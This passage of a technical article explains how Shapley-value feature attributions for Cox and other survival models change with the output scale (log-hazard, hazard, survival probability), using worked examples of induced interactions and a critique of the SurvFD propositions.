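# Additive feature attributions for hazards, survival probabilities and other transformed model outputs

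## Hazards, survival probabilities and additive attributions

An additive feature attribution explains a single prediction from a statistical or machine-learning model by splitting the output into a sum. The sum consists of a starting value, usually the average prediction over some population, plus one number for each feature (an input variable such as age or blood pressure). Analysts use these attributions to show a doctor which findings raised a patient's predicted risk, or to show a loan applicant which entries counted against the application. This works for any numerical output, and many models can express the same prediction in more than one form.

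An invented cancer patient has two recorded features, a mutation that one patient in ten carries and a late tumour stage, which half of all patients have. A model puts the death rate of a patient with neither feature at 0.05 a year. In the model, the mutation doubles this rate and late stage quadruples it, so the death rate for our patient, called the hazard, is 0.05 × 2 × 4 = 0.40 a year. Its natural logarithm, the log-hazard, is −0.92. If the hazard stays constant, the probability of being alive after two years is exp(−0.8), about 45%. These three numbers express the same prediction, and under a constant hazard each can be calculated from either of the others, but explanations of them can disagree. Under the most widely used method of attribution, the Shapley value, late stage contributes more to the log-hazard, while the mutation contributes more to the hazard and to the two-year survival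 probability.

### Hazard, cumulative hazard and survival probability

Survival analysis is the statistical study of the time until an event. The event is often death, but it can also be a relapse. *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* (Chen, 2024) gives the example of a customer cancelling a subscription. The distinguishing feature of such data is censoring, which means that observation of some people ends before the event happens, so the analyst knows only that the event time is later than the last check. Chen points out that discarding these people's data would be unwise because they may have characteristics that make the event unlikely.

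Write T for the time of the event and x for a person's features. The survival probability S(t|x) is the probability that the event has not happened by time t. It starts at 1 and never rises. The hazard is the instantaneous rate of the event at time t among those who have not yet had it:

h(t|x) = lim P(t ≤ T < t + Δt | T ≥ t, x) / Δt, as Δt shrinks to zero.

The hazard is a rate, not a probability, so it has a unit (per year, in the example) and can exceed 1. It can also rise and fall over time. The cumulative hazard H(t|x) is the integral of the hazard from time zero to t.

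The link between these quantities takes two steps. The hazard is the speed at which the survival probability falls, relative to its current level: h(t) = −S′(t)/S(t), which is the same as minus the derivative of log S(t). Integrating both sides from time zero, where S = 1, gives H(t) = −log S(t), and therefore

S(t) = exp(−H(t)).

For the patient above, H(2) = 2 × 0.40 = 0.8 and S(2) = exp(−0.8) = 0.449. Any one of these functions, if known at all times, determines the others. Its value at a single time is not enough, because the survival probability at two years depends on the hazard throughout those two years, not just at the end of them.

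### The Cox model, hazard ratios and log-odds

The best-known survival model goes back to Cox (1972), in *Regression Models and Life-Tables*. In the Cox model the hazard is

h(t|x) = h0(t) exp(b1x1 + … + bpxp).

Here h0(t) is the baseline hazard, the hazard of someone whose features are all zero. It depends only on time, while the exponential factor depends only on the features. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log h(t|x) = log h0(t) + b1x1 + … + bpxp, so the model is additive on the log-hazard scale. The survival probability is the baseline survival probability, S0(t), raised to the power exp(b1x1 + … + bpxp). *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (Langbein, Krzyziński and colleagues, 2024) gives this form alongside the hazard form.

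Raising one feature xj by one unit while holding the others fixed multiplies the hazard by exp(bj), because everything else cancels in the ratio of the new hazard to the old. This factor is the hazard ratio, and it is the same at every time and for every setting of the other features. A hazard ratio of 1.20 means a hazard 20% greater. The example of the invented patient uses a Cox model with a constant baseline hazard of 0.05 and hazard ratios of 2 for the mutation and 4 for late stage, so the coefficients are log 2 = 0.693 and log 4 = 1.386.

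Many machine-learning models keep the exponential and replace the weighted sum inside it with a more flexible function. Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models*, write the general case as h(t|x) = h0(t) exp(G(t|x)), where the risk score G may contain curved effects, interactions between features and effects that change with time. The log-hazard is still a sum of terms, but no longer has just one term per feature. Other models have no built-in scale on which terms add. Random survival forests, for instance, estimate the cumulative hazard directly by combining many decision trees.

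Logistic regression, the standard model for a yes-or-no outcome, has the same structure. If p is the probability of a yes, the model adds up its effects on the log-odds, or logit:

log(p/(1 − p)) = b0 + b1x1 + … + bpxp.

The user usually sees p, which is 1/(1 + exp(−(b0 + b1x1 + … + bpxp))). The factor exp(bj) is an odds ratio here, and the online textbook chapter *7.7 Cox regression* recommends reading hazard ratios in the same way, with "hazard" in place of "odds". A classifier with several classes produces one score, or logit, per class. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and divides each exponentiated score by their sum, so that the results add up to 1. In each of these models, the effects combine on one scale and the user may read the result on another.

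### Additive attributions and the Shapley value

Lundberg and Lee (2017) gave the now-standard definition in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, which introduced the SHAP method. They treat an explanation as a small model, g(z) = φ0 + φ1z1 + … + φMzM, in which zi is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. Six earlier explanation methods have this form. In SHAP, the constant φ0 is the base value, the average prediction over a reference population. It is what one would predict for a person about whom one knew nothing.

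The attributions must satisfy local accuracy, which means that φ1 + … + φM equals the prediction minus the base value. Many attributions satisfy this condition, since with two features any division of the total between them would. Lundberg and Lee add two more conditions. Missingness requires an absent feature to receive zero. Consistency requires that a feature's attribution not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present. Only the Shapley value meets all three conditions. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players.

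To compute it, one needs a value function v(S), the expected prediction when only the features in the set S are known and the rest vary over the reference population. The Shapley value of feature i among p features is

φi = Σ [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. The weight looks forbidding but has a simple meaning. It is the share of all p! orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore a feature's average marginal contribution over all orders in which the features can be added. With two features there are two orders, and the formula shrinks to

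φ1 = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1,2}) − v({2})].

We can apply this to the patient's log-hazard, which is the additive function log 0.05 + 0.693x1 + 1.386x2, with x1 = 1 for the mutation and x2 = 1 for late stage. We assume that the two occur independently. The base value is the expected log-hazard when neither is known, −2.996 + 0.1 × 0.693 + 0.5 × 1.386 = −2.233. The expected log-hazard is −1.609 if only the mutation is known, −1.540 if only the stage is known, and −0.916 if both are known. The mutation adds 0.624 whether it comes first (from −2.233 to −1.609) or second (from −1.540 to −0.916), so its Shapley value is 0.624. Late stage adds 0.693 in either position, so its Shapley value is 0.693. The two values sum to 1.317, which is −0.916 minus −2.233, as local accuracy requires.

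A shortcut exists for functions of this kind. When the effects are linear and do not interact, the Shapley value of feature j is bj(xj − mean of xj), here 0.693 × 0.9 and 1.386 × 0.5. Late stage has twice the coefficient but is common, so having it is less of a departure from the average. (Lundberg and Lee state this result with the model's intercept as the base value. That holds only if the weighted feature means add up to zero; in general the base value is the average prediction.)

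The same formula applies to the patient's hazard and two-year survival probability:

| Quantity explained | Nothing known (base value) | Mutation known | Stage known | Both known (prediction) | Shapley value, mutation | Shapley value, stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-hazard | −2.233 | −1.609 | −1.540 | −0.916 | 0.624 | 0.693 |
| Hazard, per year | 0.1375 | 0.250 | 0.220 | 0.400 | 0.146 | 0.116 |
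| Survival probability at 2 years | 0.772 | 0.634 | 0.648 | 0.449 | −0.169 | −0.154 |

The last row has minus signs because whatever raises the hazard lowers survival, but this does not explain the change of order. On the hazard scale, a feature's contribution also depends on which feature is added first. The mutation adds 0.1125 when it comes first and 0.180 when it comes second, and the Shapley value averages the two.

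A survival probability is a curve over time, so its attribution is a set of curves. Langbein and colleagues (2026) apply the formula separately at each time t, following an earlier method called SurvSHAP(t). Local accuracy then holds at each time, meaning that the attributions at t sum to S(t|x) minus the average survival probability at t.

These definitions take the function f as given, so they don't determine which output to explain. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), traces the differences between methods to five choices: the value function, the reference point, the path from reference to input, the perturbation distribution and the rule for passing credit through a network. The output scale is not among them, and for multiclass classifiers the survey's notation simply sets f to be the logit.

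### Marginal and conditional reference distributions

The value function needs a distribution for the features that are not yet known, and analysts use either the marginal or the conditional one. The marginal distribution draws the unknown features from the whole population, regardless of the known values. The conditional distribution draws them only from people who share the known values, so that v(S) is the expectation of f(X) given XS = xS. The two versions, which some authors call interventional and observational, agree when the features are independent but can otherwise differ a good deal. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to survey data on 25,535 Americans, leaving out body mass index. Body mass index had a marginal Shapley value of zero but a nonzero conditional one, because it correlates with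 features that the model does use. Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on whether one wants to explain the model or the data behind it. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, rejects the conditional version as causally unsound, whereas *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for conditional Shapley values, objects that the marginal version evaluates the model at implausible combinations of features. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard. This dispute is separate from the question of scale. The mutation and the tumour stage in the table are independent, so both versions give the same numbers, yet the order still changes between the log-hazard and the hazard.

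### Functional decomposition and pure effects

To see what a Shapley value contains, it helps to take the prediction function apart first. A functional decomposition writes the function as a constant, plus an effect for each single feature, plus an interaction for each pair, each triple and so on:

F(x) = f∅ + Σ fj(xj) + Σ fjk(xj, xk) + … + f1…p(x).

Many different sets of components would add up to the same function, so one needs a rule that fixes them, and the usual rule is inclusion and exclusion. Let FS(x) be the average prediction when the features in S keep their values and the others vary over the reference distribution; this is the value function again. The constant f∅ is the overall average. The effect of feature 1 is f1 = F1 − F∅. For a pair, one takes the average with both features fixed, subtracts the two averages with one fixed, and adds back the constant, which has by then gone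 out once too often:

f12 = F12 − F1 − F2 + F∅.

In general, fM is the sum of (−1)^(|M|−|S|) FS over all subsets S of M. Langbein and colleagues call each component a pure effect, because the subtraction removes everything that smaller sets of features account for. A pure effect of two or more features is an interaction, the part of their joint effect that is not the sum of separate effects. The components depend on both the function and the reference distribution. Bordt and von Luxburg show in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) that value functions and decompositions correspond one to one, so the marginal and conditional value functions each have their own decomposition.

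The Shapley value has a short expression in these terms. It gives each feature its own pure effect plus an equal share of every interaction that the feature enters:

φj = fj + ½ Σ fjk + ⅓ Σ fjkl + … + (1/p) f1…p.

Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, prove this for the marginal version, and Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, derive it from a general result about cooperative games. It follows from averaging over orderings. An interaction among three features enters the running total only when the last of the three is added, and that feature is credited with all of it. Each of the three is last equally often over all orderings, so each is credited with a third of the interaction on average. This argument doesn't require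 independent features, but according to *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022), independence is needed to identify these components with those of the classical functional analysis of variance, which are uncorrelated.

Splitting an interaction equally between features can completely hide the effect of one of them. Hiabu and colleagues take the function x1 + x2 + 2x1x2, where both features have mean zero and variance one and their correlation is 0.3. For a person with x1 = 1 and x2 = −0.7, the pure effect of the first feature is 0.4. The interaction is −0.8 and half of it goes to each feature, so the Shapley value of the first feature is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. Hiabu and colleagues call this zero misleading, and it would mislead a reader who took it to mean that the feature has no effect. If x2 is −0.8 instead, the pure effect of the first feature is still 0.4, but its Shapley value is −0.1. A change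 in an interaction can therefore reverse the sign of an attribution even when the feature's pure effect stays the same.

The same decomposition applies to the invented patient's table. On the log-hazard, the interaction between mutation and stage is −0.916 + 1.609 + 1.540 − 2.233 = 0, so each feature receives only its own pure effect. On the hazard, it is 0.400 − 0.250 − 0.220 + 0.1375 = 0.0675, an interaction induced by the transformation. Each feature receives half of this, about 0.034, in addition to its pure effect, which is 0.1125 for the mutation and 0.0825 for late stage. Because the interaction is split equally, it does not explain why the mutation ranks first. The mutation ranks first because it has the larger pure effect on the hazard, although late stage has the larger pure effect on the log-hazard. The mutation raises the expected hazard to 2/1.1 = 1.82 times its average, while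 late stage raises it to 4/2.5 = 1.6 times.

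## How a non-linear transformation creates interactions

The hypothetical patient's mutation and tumour stage interact on the hazard scale, although they do not interact on the log-hazard scale. Interactions like this arise whenever a model adds up feature effects and then passes the sum through a curved function. Their sign and size depend on the function's curvature and the features' coefficients.

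### The cross-derivative

Suppose that a model with two numerical features computes an additive score s = b1x1 + b2x2 and reports g(s), where g is a smooth function. On the scale of the score, one more unit of x1 always adds b1. On the scale of the output, the chain rule gives the effect of a small change in x1 as

∂g/∂x1 = b1 g′(s).

The slope g′(s) depends on the whole score, and x2 is part of the score. Differentiating again, this time with respect to x2, shows how the effect of x1 changes as x2 increases:

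∂²g/∂x1∂x2 = b1 b2 g″(s).

This cross-derivative measures the interaction at a point. If neither coefficient is zero, it is zero everywhere only if g″ is zero everywhere, which means g is a straight line. The same argument applies when the score is a sum of two curves, u1(x1) + u2(x2), with the slopes of the curves replacing b1 and b2.

Karaca-Mandic, Norton and Dowd (2012), in *Interaction Terms in Nonlinear Models*, illustrate this with a yes-or-no outcome that depends on age and sex. Their model has no age-by-sex term. Plotting probability against age gives an S-shaped curve for men and another for women, with the same shape but shifted sideways. At age 20 the curves have different slopes, so an extra year of age changes the probability by different amounts for men and women. They note that the same holds for exponential and logarithmic models, and they distinguish the "scale of estimation"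 from the "scale of interest". These correspond to the additive scale, on which the model's effects add up, and the output scale, on which the user reads the result.

Interactions created this way have several names. *Interactions between latent variables in count regression models* calls them natural interactions, and *Non-significant p-values?*, an article on logistic regression, calls them induced. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026), on a model of how people in a network form ties, calls them mechanical and contrasts them with conceptual interactions, which come from a non-zero interaction coefficient. "Induced interaction" is the most descriptive of these terms.

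For the three outputs introduced so far, the rule gives the following results. In the logistic row, the score includes the intercept.

| Output | g(s) | Cross-derivative | Sign if b1 and b2 have the same sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | h0 exp(s) | b1 b2 h | Always positive |
| Logistic probability | 1/(1 + exp(−s)) | b1 b2 p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) | Positive below p = 0.5, negative above |
| Survival probability | exp(−H0 exp(s)) | b1 b2 H(H − 1) exp(−H) | Negative while H is below 1, positive afterwards |

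The hazard is the simplest case because the exponential function is its own derivative. Two features that both raise the hazard always reinforce each other on this scale, and more strongly the higher the hazard already is.

### Logistic probabilities

The logistic curve has slope p(1 − p) and second derivative p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), so it bends upwards below p = 0.5 and downwards above it. If two yes/no features each add 1 to the log-odds, their joint effect on the probability therefore depends on the starting point. For someone who starts at 11.9%, either feature alone raises the probability to 26.9% and both together raise it to 50%. The joint rise is 38.1 percentage points, which is 8.1 more than the sum of the separate rises. For someone who starts at 50%, either feature alone gives 73.1% and both give 88.1%, so the joint rise is 8.1 points less than the sum. For someone who starts at 26.9%,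 the upward and downward bends cancel and the joint rise equals the sum.

This matters in medicine, where the absolute benefit of a treatment is a difference between two probabilities. *Evaluating individualized treatment effect predictions* (2022) explains that a treatment with the same effect on everyone's log-odds has a different absolute benefit for patients with different starting risks. Variation in predicted benefit therefore combines variation in starting risk with any real variation in how patients respond on the modelling scale.

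Models often contain explicit interaction terms as well. Norton, Wang and Ai (2004), in *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models*, work out the cross-derivative for a score with an added product term, b12x1x2:

b12 g′(s) + (b1 + b12x2)(b2 + b12x1) g″(s).

Setting b12 to zero leaves b1b2g″(s), the induced interaction. When b12 is not zero, the total interaction combines the induced interaction with the one specified by b12, and its sign can differ from that of b12. Norton and colleagues cite an earlier review by Ai and Norton, who examined 72 economics articles published between 1980 and 2000 that used interaction terms in non-linear models and found that none interpreted the interaction coefficient correctly.

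Their own data cover 12,365 American adults, and the outcome is whether a person visited a doctor's office in 2000. In a logistic model, age and education both raise the probability of a visit, and their product has a negative coefficient. The interaction on the probability scale averages −0.00033 but ranges from −0.00058 to +0.00016 across individuals. It is negative for everyone with a predicted probability around 0.8 and positive for about half of those around 0.2. One would expect this pattern from a negative product term plus an induced part that is positive below a probability of 0.5 and negative above it. A second model, a probit (which uses the normal distribution in place of the logistic curve), includes an interaction between being male and being uninsured. Its coefficient is not statistically significant, but the interaction on the probability scale ranges from −5.8 to +8.3 percentage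 points and is significant for many individuals.

### Survival probabilities

In a Cox model the cumulative hazard is H = H0 exp(s), where H0 is the baseline cumulative hazard at the time in question, so the derivative of H with respect to s is H itself. The first derivative of the survival probability exp(−H) is then −H exp(−H). The product rule gives the second:

−H exp(−H) + H² exp(−H) = H(H − 1) exp(−H).

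This is zero at H = 1, where the survival probability is exp(−1), about 0.37. When H is small, exp(−H) is close to 1 − H, so survival falls by about as much as H rises, and two harmful features together lower survival by more than the sum of their separate effects. When H is large, survival is already near zero. One harmful feature has then removed most of the survival probability, so a second can lower it only slightly further.

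Because the cumulative hazard grows with time, the interaction between two features in the same patient can be negative in an early year and positive in a later one. A logistic probability also has a turning point, but a patient with fixed features stays on one side of it. In survival analysis, patients cross the turning point as time passes if follow-up is long enough.

### A worked example

Let A and B be independent yes/no features, each present in half the population. In a Cox model, A doubles the hazard and B triples it. We want to explain the model's output for a patient who has both.

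On the log-hazard scale, A and B do not interact, and their coefficients are log 2 = 0.693 and log 3 = 1.099. Each feature has a value of 1 when present and 0.5 on average, so the attributions for having them are 0.693 × 0.5 = 0.35 for A and 1.099 × 0.5 = 0.55 for B.

On the hazard scale, in units of the baseline hazard h0, people with neither feature have a hazard of 1, people with only A have 2, people with only B have 3 and people with both have 6. The four groups are equally large, so the base value is (1 + 2 + 3 + 6)/4 = 3. If only A is known, the expected hazard is (2 + 6)/2 = 4. If only B is known, it is (3 + 6)/2 = 4.5. From these one obtains

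- the pure effect of A, 4 − 3 = 1;
- the pure effect of B, 4.5 − 3 = 1.5;
- the pure interaction, 6 − 4 − 4.5 + 3 = 0.5.

Each feature receives half of the interaction, so the Shapley values are 1.25 for A and 1.75 for B. They sum to 3, which is the prediction of 6 minus the base value of 3.

For yes/no features, the interaction contrast also measures interaction, without involving the population. It is the output with both features, minus the output with only A, minus the output with only B, plus the output with neither. *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors Using Relative Risk Reduction* gives the formula for hazard rates, and here the contrast is 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2. The contrast equals the cross-derivative integrated over all the values between not having and having each feature. Multiplying it by the patient's difference from the average on each feature gives the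 pure interaction. This follows from Fumagalli and colleagues' formula for functions with a product term, if the features are independent. The patient with both features is half a unit above average on each, so the pure interaction is 2 × ½ × ½ = 0.5.

Doubling the hazard at every moment squares the survival probability, as *A Review of Statistical Failure Time Models* notes for steel specimens under test. Tripling the hazard cubes the probability, and multiplying the hazard by six raises the probability to the sixth power. If the baseline cumulative hazard is 0.1, survival with neither feature is exp(−0.1) = 0.905. With only A it is exp(−0.2) = 0.819, with only B exp(−0.3) = 0.741, and with both exp(−0.6) = 0.549. After this conversion to survival probabilities, the steps are the same as for the hazard. The table shows them for this time and three later ones. With a constant baseline hazard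 of 0.05 a year, the four columns correspond to about 2, 8, 20 and 40 years.

| Baseline cumulative hazard | 0.1 | 0.382 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival with neither, S00 | 0.905 | 0.682 | 0.368 | 0.135 |
| Survival with only A, S10 | 0.819 | 0.466 | 0.135 | 0.018 |
| Survival with only B, S01 | 0.741 | 0.318 | 0.050 | 0.002 |
| Survival with both, S11 (prediction) | 0.549 | 0.101 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
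| Contrast, S11 − S10 − S01 + S00 | −0.106 | 0.000 | +0.185 | +0.115 |
| Nothing known (base value) | 0.753 | 0.392 | 0.139 | 0.039 |
| A known | 0.684 | 0.283 | 0.069 | 0.009 |
| B known | 0.645 | 0.209 | 0.026 | 0.001 |
| Pure effect of A | −0.070 | −0.108 | −0.070 | −0.030 |
| Pure effect of B | −0.108 | −0.182 | −0.113 | −0.038 |
| Pure interaction | −0.026 | 0.000 | +0.046 | +0.029 |
| Shapley value of A | −0.083 | −0.108 | −0.047 | −0.016 |
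| Shapley value of B | −0.122 | −0.182 | −0.090 | −0.023 |
| Ratio, B to A | 1.47 | 1.68 | 1.91 | 1.51 |

(Because of rounding, some sums are off by 0.001.)

The pure effect of A is the same at times 0.1 and 1.0, to three decimal places, but A's Shapley value changes from −0.083 to −0.047. Almost all of that change comes from the interaction, which lowers A's attribution by 0.013 at time 0.1 and raises it by 0.023 at time 1.0.

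The last row shows that the relative importance of the two features changes over time, although their hazard ratios do not. On the log-hazard scale the ratio of B's attribution to A's is log 3/log 2 = 1.58 at every time, and on the hazard scale it is 1.75/1.25 = 1.4. On the survival scale it starts at 1.4, because early survival is nearly one minus the cumulative hazard. It rises to about 1.92 when the baseline cumulative hazard is near 0.95, then falls towards 1 as the group with neither feature becomes the only one with appreciable survival. Having either feature is enough to lose that survival, so the Shapley value splits the loss almost equally between them, whatever their hazard ratios.

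### The moment at which survival is additive

The interaction contrast moves from −0.106 to +0.185, so it must pass through zero in between. To find where, write y for the baseline survival probability S00. The contrast is then y⁶ − y³ − y² + y, which factorises into

−y(1 − y²)(y³ + y − 1).

For y between 0 and 1, the factors y and 1 − y² are positive, so the sign depends only on y³ + y − 1. That expression increases with y and is zero at y = 0.682, where the baseline cumulative hazard is 0.382. At that time, A lowers survival by 0.217 and B lowers it by 0.365, regardless of whether the patient has the other feature, so survival is exactly additive in these two features for every patient.

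The contrast is zero at a baseline cumulative hazard of 0.382 rather than 1 because the four groups have different cumulative hazards. At that baseline, a patient with both features has a cumulative hazard six times as large, 2.29. Between these two values, the cross-derivative is negative below H = 1 and positive above it, and the negative and positive contributions to the contrast cancel. They cannot cancel if all four groups are on the same side of 1, so the contrast is always negative when the baseline cumulative hazard is below one sixth and always positive when it is above 1.

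Hazard ratios other than 2 and 3 give the same pattern. For hazard ratios r and q, the contrast at baseline survival y is y^(rq) − y^r − y^q + y. By Descartes' rule of signs, which also holds for fractional powers, this expression has at most two positive zeros. One is always y = 1, the start of follow-up. If neither hazard ratio is 1, the contrast has opposite signs near y = 0 and near y = 1, so the other zero lies in between. Any two such yes/no features that make up a Cox model therefore have exactly one level of baseline survival below 1 at which they do not interact, although a study may end before survival falls that far.

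### Proposition 3.5

Langbein and colleagues prove in their Proposition 3.5 that, for a Cox model with a linear log-hazard and mutually independent features, the functional decompositions of the hazard and of the survival probability both contain interactions. Their proof assumes that every coefficient is non-zero.

For the hazard they derive an exact formula. Write Mj for the population average of exp(bjXj), the factor by which feature j multiplies the hazard. Because the features are independent, the average of a product of such factors is the product of their averages. The four expected hazards in the definition of a pairwise interaction then combine into

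fij = h0(t) × (product of Mk over all other features k) × (exp(bixi) − Mi) × (exp(bjxj) − Mj).

In the worked example, A multiplies the hazard by 1 or 2 (1.5 on average), and B multiplies it by 1 or 3 (2 on average). For the patient with both, the formula gives (2 − 1.5) × (3 − 2) = 0.5, as before. For a patient with only A, it gives (2 − 1.5) × (1 − 2) = −0.5. So the sign of a pure interaction depends on the patient as well as the model, even on the hazard scale, where the cross-derivative has the same sign everywhere. The interaction is positive when the patient's two factors are both above average or both below, and zero when either is exactly average.

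The induced interactions can be large. Langbein and colleagues simulated a Cox model with a baseline hazard of 0.03, three independent standard normal features and coefficients of 0.4, −0.8 and −0.6. They plotted the attributions for one person with the values −1.265, 2.416 and −0.644, and found non-zero interactions on the hazard and survival scales although the log-hazard had none. By the product formula, the average hazard is 0.054 and this person's hazard is 0.004. The pure effects of the first two features are −0.024 and −0.048, and their interaction is +0.021, nearly as large as the first feature's pure effect. Without interactions, the average hazard plus the three pure effects would be −0.006, and a hazard cannot be negative. The interactions keep the total above zero when several features lower the hazard at once.

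The proof for survival has a gap. Langbein and colleagues argue that the decomposition of survival must also contain interactions because survival is a strictly monotone function of the integral of the hazard, but strictly monotone functions can also remove interactions. The logarithm is one such function, and applying it to the hazard removes every interaction by returning the log-hazard. In a Cox model, a monotone transformation also removes the interactions from the survival probability, since log(−log S) is the log of the cumulative hazard, which is additive.

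The cross-derivative, which depends on curvature, shows that if two features vary continuously, the survival probability contains an interaction between them whenever the baseline cumulative hazard is above zero. If there were no interaction at some such time, the cross-derivative would be zero throughout the features' range, which requires a cumulative hazard of exactly 1 for every combination of values. That is impossible, because the cumulative hazard changes with the features. With yes/no features, the interaction vanishes only at the single moment found above, when the contrast is zero. Proposition 3.5 is therefore true of the survival curve as a whole, but not of every point on it.

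### What a single attribution hides

A Shapley value does not show how much of it comes from interaction. At a baseline cumulative hazard of 1.0, the patient with both features has a Shapley value of −0.047 for A, which is the sum of a pure effect of −0.070 and half the interaction, +0.023. For a patient with A but not B, the pure effect is the same but the interaction has the opposite sign, so the Shapley value of A is −0.093. On the log-hazard scale, A has an attribution of 0.35 in both patients. At a baseline cumulative hazard of 0.1, the Shapley value of A on the survival scale is instead larger in magnitude for the patient with both features (−0.083) than for the patient with only A (−0.056). Someone who compared the two patients' explanations on the survival scale might conclude that the model treats A differently in each, even though A doubles the hazard in both.

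Averaging over patients can hide the interaction completely. Analysts often measure a feature's overall importance by averaging the sizes of its Shapley values, ignoring their signs. For A at a baseline cumulative hazard of 1.0, the size is 0.047 for half the population and 0.093 for the other half, so the average is 0.070, exactly the size of the pure effect. Hiabu and colleagues warn that contributions can cancel in this measure. They suggest adding the sizes of the components instead, with each interaction still divided by the number of features in it, which gives 0.070 + 0.023 = 0.093.

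Langbein and colleagues separated pairwise interactions from the effects of individual features in a model of survival with uveal melanoma, a cancer of the eye, using a validation set of 77 patients. After they removed the interactions, patients with similar values of a feature also had more similar attributions for it. A small tumour diameter and a low rate of cell division each raised predicted survival, and the interaction between them was negative. Langbein and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that the two features are partly redundant in the model. That may be right, since the model consists of decision trees, which can represent interactions. But two features that both lower the hazard will also show a negative interaction on the survival scale if their effects add up on the log-hazard scale, as long as the cumulative hazard stays below 1. Computing the same interaction on the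 log-hazard scale would show how much of it was in the model before the transformation.

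## How constant effects come to look time-dependent

Transforming the log-hazard into a survival probability can make a constant effect look time-dependent. Feature A in the worked example doubles the hazard at every moment, yet its pure effect on survival goes from −0.070 to −0.108 and back to −0.070 as the baseline cumulative hazard rises from 0.1 to 1. A drug whose effect gradually wears off could produce a similar curve, so an analyst who sees only the attributions for survival cannot tell whether a feature's effect on the hazard changes over time or stays constant.

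### Sorting effects by their dependence on time

In February 2026 Langbein and colleagues introduced SurvFD, short for survival functional decomposition, to separate the two cases. It applies the functional decomposition at every time t and sorts the pure effects into two groups:

F(t|x) = f∅(t) + Σ fM(t|x) [sets M in D*] + Σ fM(x) [all other sets M].

F can be the log-hazard, the hazard or the survival probability. D* is the collection of sets of one or more features whose pure effect changes with time for at least one person. All other sets have effects that are constant over time, possibly zero.

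Langbein and colleagues write the risk score G, the part of the log-hazard that depends on the features, as a sum of components gM and compare the sorting with this formula, which they treat as the ground truth. Let D be the collection of sets whose component changes with time. For G = 0.4x1 log(t + 1) − 0.8x2, D contains only the set {x1}. The sorting succeeds if D* = D.

### When the log-hazard recovers the formula

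Theorem 3.2 gives conditions under which D* = D on the log-hazard scale. The features must be mutually independent, and G must have one of two forms:

- (i) it is linear in the features, with products such as x1x2 allowed as interactions;
- (ii) it is a sum of single-feature effects, which may be curved.

In both cases, the coefficients or curves may change with time. The log baseline hazard, log h0(t), is the same for everyone, so it enters only f∅(t). Under form (ii), the pure effect of a feature is its component minus that component's average, and all interactions cancel.

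The proof for form (i) assumes that every feature has mean zero. This makes the result less general for the sorting, although Langbein and colleagues describe the assumption as involving no loss of generality. Take G = t·x1x2, where x1 and x2 are independent yes/no features, each present in half the population. If only x1 is known, the average of G is 0.5t·x1, so the pure effect of x1 is 0.5t(x1 − 0.5). This changes with time, although the formula has no separate term for x1. Subtracting each feature's mean makes the theorem apply again, but the rewritten formula contains the terms 0.5t(x1 − 0.5) and 0.5t(x2 − 0.5). Whether x1 has a time-dependent effect of its own thus depends on which value of x2 is set to zero.

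### How an interaction spreads to its members

Theorem 3.3 concerns more general risk scores. Suppose that the features are independent and that exactly one component of G changes with time, an interaction among the features in a set Z:

G(t|x) = gZ(t|x) + Σ gM(x), where Z has at least two features but not all of them.

On the log-hazard scale, a smaller set L inside Z may have a time-dependent pure effect even if its own component is constant, which Langbein and colleagues call downward propagation. There is no upward propagation on this scale, because a larger set L that contains Z keeps a constant pure effect if its own component is constant.

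Their example for the first part has three independent standard normal features and

G = x1² + x2 + x3 + x1x2²t.

The component for x1 alone is x1², which is constant. To get the pure effect of x1, hold x1 fixed and average over the other two features. Since x2 and x3 have mean zero and x2² has mean one, the result is x1² + t·x1. The average of G over all three features is 1. Subtracting it gives

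f1(t|x) = x1² + t·x1 − 1.

Because the average of x2² is not zero, part of the interaction becomes an effect of x1 alone that grows with time. The same steps give x2 as the pure effect of x2, which does not depend on t because x1 averages to zero. The remaining interaction is t·x1(x2² − 1).

For a person with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the term x1x2²t is zero, so G has the same value at every time. But the pure effect of x1 is t and the interaction is −t. The Shapley value splits the interaction equally, which gives t/2 to x1 and −t/2 to x2. Both attributions grow in magnitude without limit, while the quantity they explain, the person's log-hazard relative to the average, does not change.

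The second part of the theorem holds because gZ ignores every feature outside Z. In the example, the average of x1x2²t is the same whether or not x3 is known. The formula for the three-way effect contains each such average twice, with opposite signs, so the two copies cancel. This argument works for any set that contains a feature outside Z. It also extends to several time-dependent interactions, because the decomposition of a sum is the sum of the decompositions.

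Langbein and colleagues conclude that the log-hazard is the only scale that reflects the true interaction structure "without transformation-induced artifacts". That is accurate, but the log-hazard scale has a distortion of its own, since Theorem 3.3 involves no transformation. How serious this is depends on how one interprets the formula. The example can also be written as x1² + t·x1 + x2 + x3 + t·x1(x2² − 1), which gives x1 a time-dependent term of its own. Averaged over the population, the effect of x1 does change with time, and f1 correctly reflects this. A reader is misled only if they infer that the effect of x1 changes with time at every value of x2.

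### Spread in every direction on the hazard scale

Corollary 3.4 keeps the assumptions of Theorem 3.3 and moves to the hazard and the survival probability. There, both smaller sets inside Z and larger sets around it may have time-dependent pure effects although their components in G are constant. Langbein and colleagues demonstrate this with

G = x3 + l(t)x1x2,

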